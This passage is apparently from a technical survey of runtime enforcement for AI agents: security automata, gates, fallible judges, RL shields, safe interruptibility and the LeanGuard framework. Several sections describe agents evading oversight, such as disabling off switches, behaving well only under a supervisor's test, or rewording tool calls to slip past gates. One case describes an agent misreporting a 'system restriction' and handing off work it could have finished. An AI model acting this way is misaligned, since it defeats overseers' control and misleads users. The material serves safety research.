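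*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, a related paper by the same researchers, extends the theory to programs that may run forever. It proves that edit automata can enforce any *renewal property*, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a computer can decide whether each finite run complies. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are permitted. A permitted run can fall out of compliance for a while, but it always returns to compliance, and each time the monitor releases the actions it has been holding.

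Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. To enforce this rule, the monitor holds back the program's actions until the program attempts the audit, then carries them all out.

Even a monitor that can hold actions back cannot enforce some rules. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens files 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on. This run is permitted, because the program eventually closes each file. But some file is always open, so a monitor that waited until none were open would hold the actions back forever.

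Holding an action back also works only if the monitor can decide whether to allow it before anything outside its control has to respond. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Changes to files are easier to hold back. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of a coding agent's commands in a disposable layer of the file system and keeps the effects only if the policy allows them.

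### Gates for irreversible actions

Ray studies gates that can neither delay an action nor undo it. Shields and many guardrail products work this way. The gate receives the proposed action, the history of effects so far, and answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message contains personal data. Ray's first theorem assumes that these answers come from an *oracle*, a source that is always right.

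A good gate must be both sound and transparent. It is *sound* if the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes, and *transparent* if it never changes or blocks anything when the agent's proposals already comply with the rule. Meeting only one requirement is easy, because a gate can block everything to be sound or allow everything to be transparent.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when two conditions hold:

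- The rule is a safety property that permits at least one sequence.
- The gate's program can recognise which finite sequences are still good, meaning that they contain no bad prefix.

A gate for such a rule is simple to build. It tracks the sequence so far and refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix. It never interferes with a compliant agent, because a compliant agent never proposes one.

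To see why no other rule works, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite sequence x has no bad prefix, which means that every beginning of x is also the beginning of some permitted sequence. Let an agent propose the actions of x one at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, also begin a permitted sequence, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows all of x, so it isn't sound. Ray shows that a gate cannot avoid this by making random choices.

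The payment rule is the simplest example of the problem. The gate has to decide as soon as the agent proposes a payment. Blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, but if the gate allows it and the agent never confirms, the money has already been sent. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because an equivalent payment creates the same problem and a different action would change what a compliant agent does. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation came, but Ray's gate cannot.

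A designer can often rewrite such a rule so that a gate can enforce it. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by keeping a record of which payments the user has confirmed. The designer could also have the agent's payment function create a draft, which ordinary code releases after confirmation. Neither change works if the confirmation is a receipt from the supplier, since that can come only after the payment.

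Substituting a permitted action for a forbidden one doesn't let a gate enforce more rules, but it can make the gate more useful. If payments to Alice are capped at 100, she has received 70, and the agent proposes another 40, the gate could transfer 30 instead of blocking the request. This helps only if Alice accepts part payment.

### Checking whether rules ever forbid anything

A rule set may contain a mistake that prevents it from ever blocking anything. Ray proves that no tool can detect this before deployment for every rule set if the rule language includes two counters that a rule can increase, decrease and test for zero.

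The proof uses a standard result about *Minsky machines*, which are simple computers with two such counters and a list of instructions. They can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it halts. Ray converts each machine into a rule set that forbids the action on which the machine would halt, so the rule set forbids something exactly when the machine halts. A gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time, since it only has to update the counters at each step, but no general method can determine in advance whether it will ever block an action.

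Ray then describes a restricted language in which an algorithm can check whether the rules ever forbid anything. The rules can remember items such as a user's name and check whether two are equal. Counters can only increase, and each test compares one counter, or that counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A rule that applies to each recipient separately can use only that recipient's counters. The algorithm needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, but it may still take a very long time.

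Under these restrictions, with a cap of 100 in whole units, the algorithm needs to distinguish only the totals from 0 to 100 and "over 100", because a total that has passed the cap never comes back down. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because a sequence that breaks the cap for Alice still breaks it after the algorithm removes everyone else's transfers.

This language can express caps, rate limits, bans on sending after revocation, and rules that require a login before access. It cannot express a cap that subtracts refunds, because the total would have to go down, or "never pay Bob more than Alice", because that compares two counters. For rules it can express, the algorithm checks only whether they can forbid something, so whoever writes the rule still has to judge whether it forbids the right things.

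### The payments assistant's rules

With a daily cap of 100 per recipient, the gate would handle the following requests on one day like this:

| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total so far | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| 70 to Alice | 0 | Allow |
| 40 to Alice | 70 | Block, since the total would be 110 |
| 30 to Alice | 70 | Allow |
| 60 to Bob | 0 | Allow |
| 60 to Carol | 0 | Allow |

The blocked transfer leaves Alice's total at 70, so the later transfer of 30 can go through. By the end of the day, 220 has left the account, but no recipient has received more than 100, so the rule has held. If its author meant to limit the user's total loss to 100 a day, the rule fails to cover that. The assistant can also pay Alice 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after, so a limit on any 24-hour period would need a different rule.

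The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap between the safety of single actions and the safety of a whole task. It finds that runtime monitors guarantee safety for only one step or a short stretch of steps, and that no current system bridges the gap reliably at scale.

Ray's theorem assumes that the cap's clock is correct, so its guarantee doesn't hold if the assistant can reset the date on the machine it runs on. The revocation rule doesn't need a clock. The gate sets one flag when the user revokes access and blocks every later attempt to send.

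History-based rules like these fail if the gate's record of events is incomplete or false. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of how well tool-using agents resist prompt injection. A typical rule required approval before any destructive action. In runs by agents using GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of runs with no attack.

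The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules could only flag risky types of action, much as a keyword list would. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Rules that checked where a payee's details came from were more precise. But when an attacker could add false information to the record, a simple version of this check missed 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each payee to the lookup that produced it, without losing any detections.

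The ban on emailing personal data outside an approved list is also a safety property, since a forbidden email breaks it at a definite moment. A gate could enforce the ban exactly if it had an oracle to identify personal data, but otherwise enforcement is only as reliable as the judge that identifies the data.

### Errors in a fallible judge

A judge can *miss* a violation or raise a *false alarm* about a harmless action. Most judges give each action a score, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The information available about an action limits how few false alarms a judge can raise at a given miss rate. Changing the gate around the judge cannot get past that limit unless the change adds information.

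Even a low miss rate can become a serious problem over many steps. If every step is a violation and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss in H steps is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With β = 5% and H = 20, this chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Keeping it to 5% over the same 20 steps would require a miss rate of about 0.26%.

This calculation fits a persistent attacker better than ordinary use. If only one step in ten is a violation, on average, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps falls to about 10%. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request exactly, but rewording it could produce a different answer.

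If either judge can block an action, adding a second judge catches more violations only to the extent that the two miss different ones. Two judges that each miss 5% of violations would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they always missed the same violations. The second judge can also add false alarms.

In practice, language models tend to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Both results fit a standard formula for the effective number of judges,

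k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation. All nine judges in the second study were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Both studies concern judges used for evaluation, so judges of tool calls may share errors to a different degree.

### Ray's experiments with judges

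Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo (97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals). Ray measured *AUC*, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen attacker's goal higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. The judges received only the instructions, not the conversation or tool outputs, so their accuracy in a working agent could be higher or lower.

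Ray also tried setting each judge's threshold from known violations, using a method that keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen target. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future violations resemble the known ones. Each test used about half of the 35 violations to set the threshold. With 17 or 18 examples, even a threshold at the lowest score among them can only guarantee an expected miss rate below about 1 in 18 or 19, which is more than 5%, so every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% target. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. More examples would allow a stricter target but would not make the judge better at telling violations from legitimate instructions.

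The guarantee also assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the judge. In Ray's tests, altering the text that the judges saw raised the miss rate for most of them.

A further experiment placed judges inside a working agent. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted AgentDojo tasks while under attack, in 949 episodes for each version of the gate:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Task success |
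|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45 | 0% | 0.254 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 0.243 |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 0.180 |

The smaller judge's gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 0.264 to 0.163. The larger judge's gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks across all the tasks was not statistically significant.

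The smaller judge probably didn't succeed by recognising attacks. In a separate test, Ray gave judges pairs with the same action and text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave both versions the same score in 108 of 123 pairs, while a 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorised version, with the instruction from the tool's output, as riskier in 116.

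When Ray repeated the experiment on the 389 episodes where attacks could succeed, some attacks succeeded only with a gate present. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes this to blocked agents trying something else, which can lead them into a different attack. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since repeating the runs without the gate changed the number of successful attacks from 45 to 38.

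How well a gate works depends partly on how the agent responds to a block. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, yet one may stop after a block while the other proposes a new violation. A designer cannot see this difference in recordings of ungated runs and therefore has to test the agent with the gate in place. For the same reason, replays such as Kekatos and colleagues' are limited evidence of how well a gate prevents violations.

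Gates can increase an agent's task success, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found when it tested small Python checks on tool arguments and the state of a database. The checks stopped the agent from making unnoticed changes to the data that would have left it unable to finish the task. Unlike a judge looking for personal data, these checks only tested conditions that code could decide.

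## Shields, and how a learner responds to being overridden

To enforce the payments assistant's daily cap, a gate only has to add up past transfers. Physical systems often need a check that looks ahead, because an action can make an accident unavoidable before it happens. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain *shields*, which are gates whose rules a program computes in advance from a model of the environment. Agents often train with the shield running, so they may learn to avoid its interventions.

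### How a program computes a shield

The designer supplies a safety property, written in a formal language, and an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out probabilities and most details, but it has to include everything the environment might do that matters for the safety property.

One example is a small water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 9. At each step the agent either opens or closes the inlet valve. In the model, opening it raises the level by 1 or 2, and closing it lowers the level by 0 or 1.

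The program treats this as a game. The agent chooses the valve setting, and the environment then chooses any change in level that the model allows. The agent wins if the level never leaves the permitted range. To solve the game, the program starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until no such state remains. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside that region.

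For the small tank, the program has nothing to remove, and the shield is a short table:

| Level | Open the valve | Close the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Block, since the level could fall to 0 |
| 2 to 7 | Allow | Allow |
| 8 or 9 | Block, since the level could reach 10 or 11 | Allow |

Now suppose that frequent switching wears out the valve, so the agent has to keep each new setting for two steps. If the agent opens the valve at level 6, the first step takes the level to 7 or 8, which is still within range. But the valve has to stay open for another step, which could take the level to 10. The program therefore removes "level 8, with one more step open" from the safe set, and the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 5. For the same reason, it blocks the agent from closing the valve when the level is below 3.

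Alshiekh and colleagues' tank holds 100 litres and takes in up to 2 litres a second, and its valve must wait at least three seconds between switches. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

They prove that a shield built this way never lets the agent break the rule, provided the environment fits the model. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, taking that action would create a chance of breaking the rule whatever the agent did next. These two properties correspond to soundness and transparency in Ray's theorem about gates.

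### When the model is wrong

Suppose the true inflow can be 3. At level 7 the shield still allows the agent to open the valve, and the level can reach 10. The shield checked the action and the agent didn't tamper with anything, but the shield's rule was computed for a lower maximum inflow, so it doesn't prevent the harm.

A smaller departure from the model can also leave the agent unprotected. Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee safety only in environments that fit the model, so in their game the agent wins as soon as the environment departs from it. Taken literally, this means the shield allows every action from then on. If an inflow of 3, which the model rules out, takes the tank from level 4 to level 7, the tank is still safe, but the shield no longer protects it. A designer could avoid this by having the shield raise an alarm or switch to a cautious fallback when it observes something the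 model rules out.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. This burden varies a lot. The gate for the payments assistant's cap needs almost no model, because each request includes the amount that will leave the account. A shield for an agent that can run arbitrary programs would need a model of what those programs could do to files and networks. That is much harder to write than a model of a tank.

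### Simplex and runtime assurance

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes shielding as a counterpart to *Simplex* architectures, an older approach from control engineering. In a Simplex system, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switching module hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can keep it safe. *Runtime assurance* is the general term for designs like this.

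For the small tank without the switching delay, the simple controller could open the valve at level 4 or below and close it above level 4. This rule keeps the level between 1 and 9 from any permitted starting point. Engineers would have to verify the rule, the switching module and the model they rely on, but not the complex controller.

A shield usually replaces one action and then lets the agent choose the next. Simplex can leave the simple controller in charge for longer, which may reduce performance more but gives engineers a complete fallback to test. For a software agent, the simplest fallback is to stop. Stopping works for the payments assistant, since an unsent payment can usually wait, but it would not work for the tank at level 1, because the water can keep draining while the valve is closed.

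### Training with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces unsafe ones. If the agent ranks several proposals, the shield carries out the first safe one.

With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a proposal that the shield replaced. The designer can penalize the unsafe proposal or credit it with whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, since the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid the action, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training. A clean safety record during training doesn't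 show that the agent is safe without the shield.

In their experiments, shields usually helped the agents learn. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, and it learned faster than a car without one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must or must not surface, without changing the agent's performance. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, the only shielded agent to find the best path was one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked proposals. The agents that received penalties settled on worse paths.

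### Shields for environments with unavoidable risk

A shield that allows only risk-free actions is of little use when every action carries some risk. In Parr and Russell's maze, where one move in five slips sideways, such a shield would block any move with even a small chance of leading to a pit, and sometimes that would rule out every move.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. They define an action's risk as the probability of reaching a bad state after taking it, assuming that the agent then behaves as safely as possible. Their *δ-shield* allows an action if

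δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with risks up to 2%. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything.

Jansen and colleagues tested δ-shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They learned a model of the ghosts by watching them in small mazes, then computed the risk of being caught within ten steps. The results cover the 300 games of training:

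| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still rescued it often enough to raise its score. A longer horizon would take more computation, and errors in the learned model would build up over more steps. The largest shield already took about six hours to compute on a single processor core.

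In a second test, a simulated forklift had to avoid other vehicles while delivering packages. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

### Small risks that add up

A δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still break the rule with high probability, because the shield assumes the agent will act safely after each risky step.

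Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% chance of an accident. At each of the first two, the agent can continue safely or take a risky action with its own 10% chance of an accident. If the total risk must stay below 20%, the agent can take one risky action, for a total of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but not two, which would raise the total to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But a δ-shield compares the same two numbers at both stages, 19% for the risky action and 10% for the safe one, so it allows both risky actions or neither. To allow exactly one, a shield needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

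Even with a memory, no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive for every problem of this kind. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. In each room, one action always causes an accident and the other is always safe. The designer accepts an accident probability of at most 50%. A robot that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is. But a shield that allows the dangerous action in the left room and in the right room also allows a robot to take it in both, which makes an accident certain.

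When the robot is in the left room and proposes the reckless action, the shield has no way to determine what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a robot that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block recklessness in the right room, where it will interfere with the other acceptable robot.

Heck and colleagues decide in advance how to allocate the permitted risk. Their *online shield* first allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds actions that the agent proposed, as long as the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. It cannot update during an episode because that would break the guarantee.

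They compared several shields around a "greedy" agent, one trained for reward without regard to safety:

| Shield | Power management, 5% limit: risk | Power management: actions allowed | Drone delivery, 20% limit: risk | Drone delivery: actions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Absolute safety | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
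| Online shield | 4.7% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

This δ-shield compares risks by their difference, because the ratio version allows no risk when the safest action has none. In both tasks, the δ-shield allowed every action and broke the limit. The online shield stayed within the limit and blocked fewer actions than the absolute-safety shield, though it still blocked almost half of the agent's proposed actions in the drone task.

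These guarantees assume that the designer knows every transition probability, which other researchers are trying to relax. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shielding with learning the model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends shields to agents that learn from recorded data. Heck and colleagues also describe a 2025 method that trains a neural network to tell safe from unsafe actions. Such a method doesn't require a hand-written model, but the safety check then relies on a learned component, as it does with a language-model judge.

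### What an interrupted agent learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The operator wants the robot to keep working outside in dry weather, but the interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors.

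They show the effect exactly in a smaller example with two positions. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second position. There it normally earns another 1, but an interruption reduces this to 0. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the agent does best by moving, for a total value of 2. If it is interrupted in the second position at least half the time, moving is worth at most

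1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

where the last term is the most it could earn from the third step onward. Staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. An agent that learns the true value of each choice will therefore stay in the position where nobody interrupts it.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This is different from whether the interruption works. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that code can make any policy interruptible by replacing its actions, but doing so may change what the agent learns.

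### Intended and executed policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to shields, human overseers and physical damage. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P(a | π, s) to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. P gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The *intended* policy is π, and the *executed* policy is what happens after any override (Langlois and Everitt call them "virtual" and "empirical"). For a preemptive shield, P removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. P can also depend on the whole policy, as it would if a supervisor tested the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

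An agent can gain reward by avoiding overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where the override is weaker, for example by hiding from an overseer or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also choose actions, or a form of policy, that don't trigger the override. For example, a policy might learn to look harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. They call this pressure an *adversarial policy incentive*. "Incentive" here describes which policies the learning method favours, so the agent doesn't need to understand that it has a supervisor in either case.

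### Which learning methods respond to overrides

The simplest learning method tries out whole policies and keeps whichever gets the most reward. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy and favour the better variants, work this way. Each policy's reward depends on the actions that are executed, so anything that reduces overrides that lower reward improves its score. Maximising reward directly therefore creates both incentives.

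Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the *Bellman optimality* equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + β E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available there, E is the average over possible next states, and β is the discount on later rewards. The override function P doesn't appear. The equation uses the action that was carried out and calculates later rewards as if the agent will be free to choose the best action next time, even if a shield would block it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges on the best policy for an environment with no overrides, so the agent has neither incentive.

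The proof requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action prevents this, so the learner may never correct its initial estimate of that action's value. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail at random, with a failure rate that shrinks towards zero. Such failures may be acceptable when the interruption keeps a warehouse robot out of the rain, but not when a shield prevents a fatal crash.

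The result also depends on which action the training data record. Suppose a robot tries to go through a door and the shield makes it stay where it is. If the data record "stay", Q-learning updates its estimate for staying and ignores the override. If they record "go through the door", the learner treats the override as a property of the door, like any other obstacle, and may look for a door that opens. Alshiekh and colleagues' option of crediting the proposed action with the replacement's reward works the second way.

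Sarsa is similar, but it updates its estimates using the agent's next action instead of the best one available. When overrides are possible, "next action" can mean two things. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the intended policy. It converges on the same policy as Q-learning and has neither incentive. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the agent carried out. Its estimates include the effect of future overrides, so it has the state incentive. But it chooses its current action as if nothing will override that action, so it lacks the policy incentive. In some environments, Empirical Sarsa's equations have no solution.

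*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had distinguished how agents respond to overrides by whether they use *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, or *on-policy* methods such as Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, so Langlois and Everitt conclude that this distinction doesn't predict an agent's response.

### A supervisor that tests the agent first

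Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where the reward function has a flaw. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task properly or exploit the flaw. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real.

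Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs:

| Method | Task it chooses | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
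| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose the real task and completed it properly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by behaving well in the supervisor's test and exploiting the flaw in the reward outside it. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa were overridden almost every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may still be the most desirable agents, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

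Two environments adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* show the disadvantage of ignoring overrides. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but afterwards many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. A method that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores the loss of control caused by the whisky, unless the designer records the two kinds of interference differently. If the designer recorded the agent's intended action after it drank, the randomness would become part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

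An agent can also learn to defeat a check that is itself learned. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent did this to a filter that was supposed to block its unsafe actions.

### How far this applies to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model. Developers often train language-model agents with *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more likely when high reward follows it. In the basic version, each training episode changes the model in the direction

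Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action the model proposed at step t, sₜ is what it had observed, and Gₜ is the total reward that followed. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that would most increase the probability of that action.

Published work doesn't settle whether policy gradient methods are safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists them among the methods that are not, but says a simple modification can sometimes fix this. It cites Orseau and Armstrong, who conclude more cautiously that it is unclear whether all algorithms, including those that search directly over policies, can easily be made safely interruptible.

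The formula suggests an answer, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. When a gate blocks a language model's tool call, the scaffold typically returns an error message and the model continues. The training data then contain the model's proposed call followed by the error, so the block looks like part of the environment. If the model later finds another route to the same reward, or words its calls so that the gate allows them, training makes that behavior more likely. Policy-gradient training with a gate in place should therefore create the state incentive, and at least the part of the policy incentive that concerns the model's own proposals. The strength of the effect depends on how often the model happens to find a way around the gate, since training can't reinforce something the model never tries.

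The effect of overrides that depend on the model's behaviour elsewhere is less clear. In Langlois and Everitt's simulation test, evolution strategies learned to behave well for the supervisor because they scored the policy as a whole. The policy-gradient formula includes only actions recorded in the episode, so it gives no direct credit for passing a supervisor's test that isn't part of that record. But the same network produces the model's behaviour in both the test and the episode, so what it learns in one could still carry over to the other.

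Developers might try to remove these incentives by discarding every episode in which the gate intervened. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. If the gate is fallible, one likely bias is that the only violations the model learns from are those the gate missed, since they stay in the data with their rewards.

If the developer adds the gate only after training, these incentives cannot shape the policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between a training process and the policy it produces, comparing the trained policy to a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, although a designer who knew of the change would have built the thermostat differently. A frozen policy likewise generally does not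 adapt when its actions start to have different effects, whereas the training process does.

A language model fits this comparison less well than a thermostat does. Even with frozen parameters, it can read the error message and try something else within the same conversation, as the blocked agents in Ray's experiments appear to have done. Adding the gate after training keeps the model from practising against that gate, but it doesn't remove a general habit of working around obstacles, which the model could have learned from any training task that rewarded persistence.

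## Tool allowlists and guardrail frameworks

A *guardrail framework* is software that lets developers write and enforce rules on a trained language-model agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The simplest rule restricts the agent to a list of permitted tools. Other rules can depend on a call's arguments, what the agent has already done, or where a piece of data came from.

### One transfer from proposal to verdict

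Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a framework that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Suppose LeanGuard protects the payments assistant, which has already sent Alice 70 today under a daily cap of 100. The model now proposes another payment:

```
transfer(recipient = "Alice", amount = 40)
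```

The scaffold intercepts this call before it reaches the bank and checks that a tool named `transfer` exists and that the arguments have the right names and types. Other code then collects the facts that the rules need, such as today's total for Alice and whether the user has revoked access, from the bank's records and a log of earlier calls. It doesn't treat anything the model writes or reads in a document as evidence, so an invoice stating that the user has already approved the payment has no effect on the check.

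LeanGuard next looks up the rules for the transfer tool. A *permit* authorises a class of actions, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* blocks an action outright. LeanGuard allows the call only if all of the following hold:

- At least one permit applies.
- The call meets every requirement.
- No forbid applies.
- No rule produces an error.

The last condition covers missing records. Without it, a rule against paying from a frozen account could let a payment through whenever the account's status was missing.

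Here the new total would be 110, which exceeds the cap, so LeanGuard refuses the call. If the model had proposed 30, LeanGuard would have logged the payment as dispatched before contacting the bank. It could then block a repeat payment while the result of the first was still unknown.

After refusing a call, a guardrail can simply tell the model that the call did not run. LeanGuard can also return the names of the failed rules and a hint, which in this case might be that Alice can receive only 30 more today. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, this feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents met the missing condition and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% without it. Some of the remaining actions had no version that the rules would permit.

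An agent can mishandle even a specific refusal. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a case in which a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, but the gate required a new confirmation for each attempt. Instead of asking the customer to confirm again, the agent apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the conversation to a human.

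Sankar and colleagues also tested a program that searches for a small change to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the new call. For the payment to Alice, it could propose an amount of 30. On recorded refusals, it found a change in 88 of the 252 cases where an argument was at fault, usually within a few milliseconds. The proof doesn't establish that the user wants the new call.

### Results measured against a written policy

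Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company, each with a written policy. Without LeanGuard, agents running on five Qwen models made at least 33 data-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and with LeanGuard they made none.

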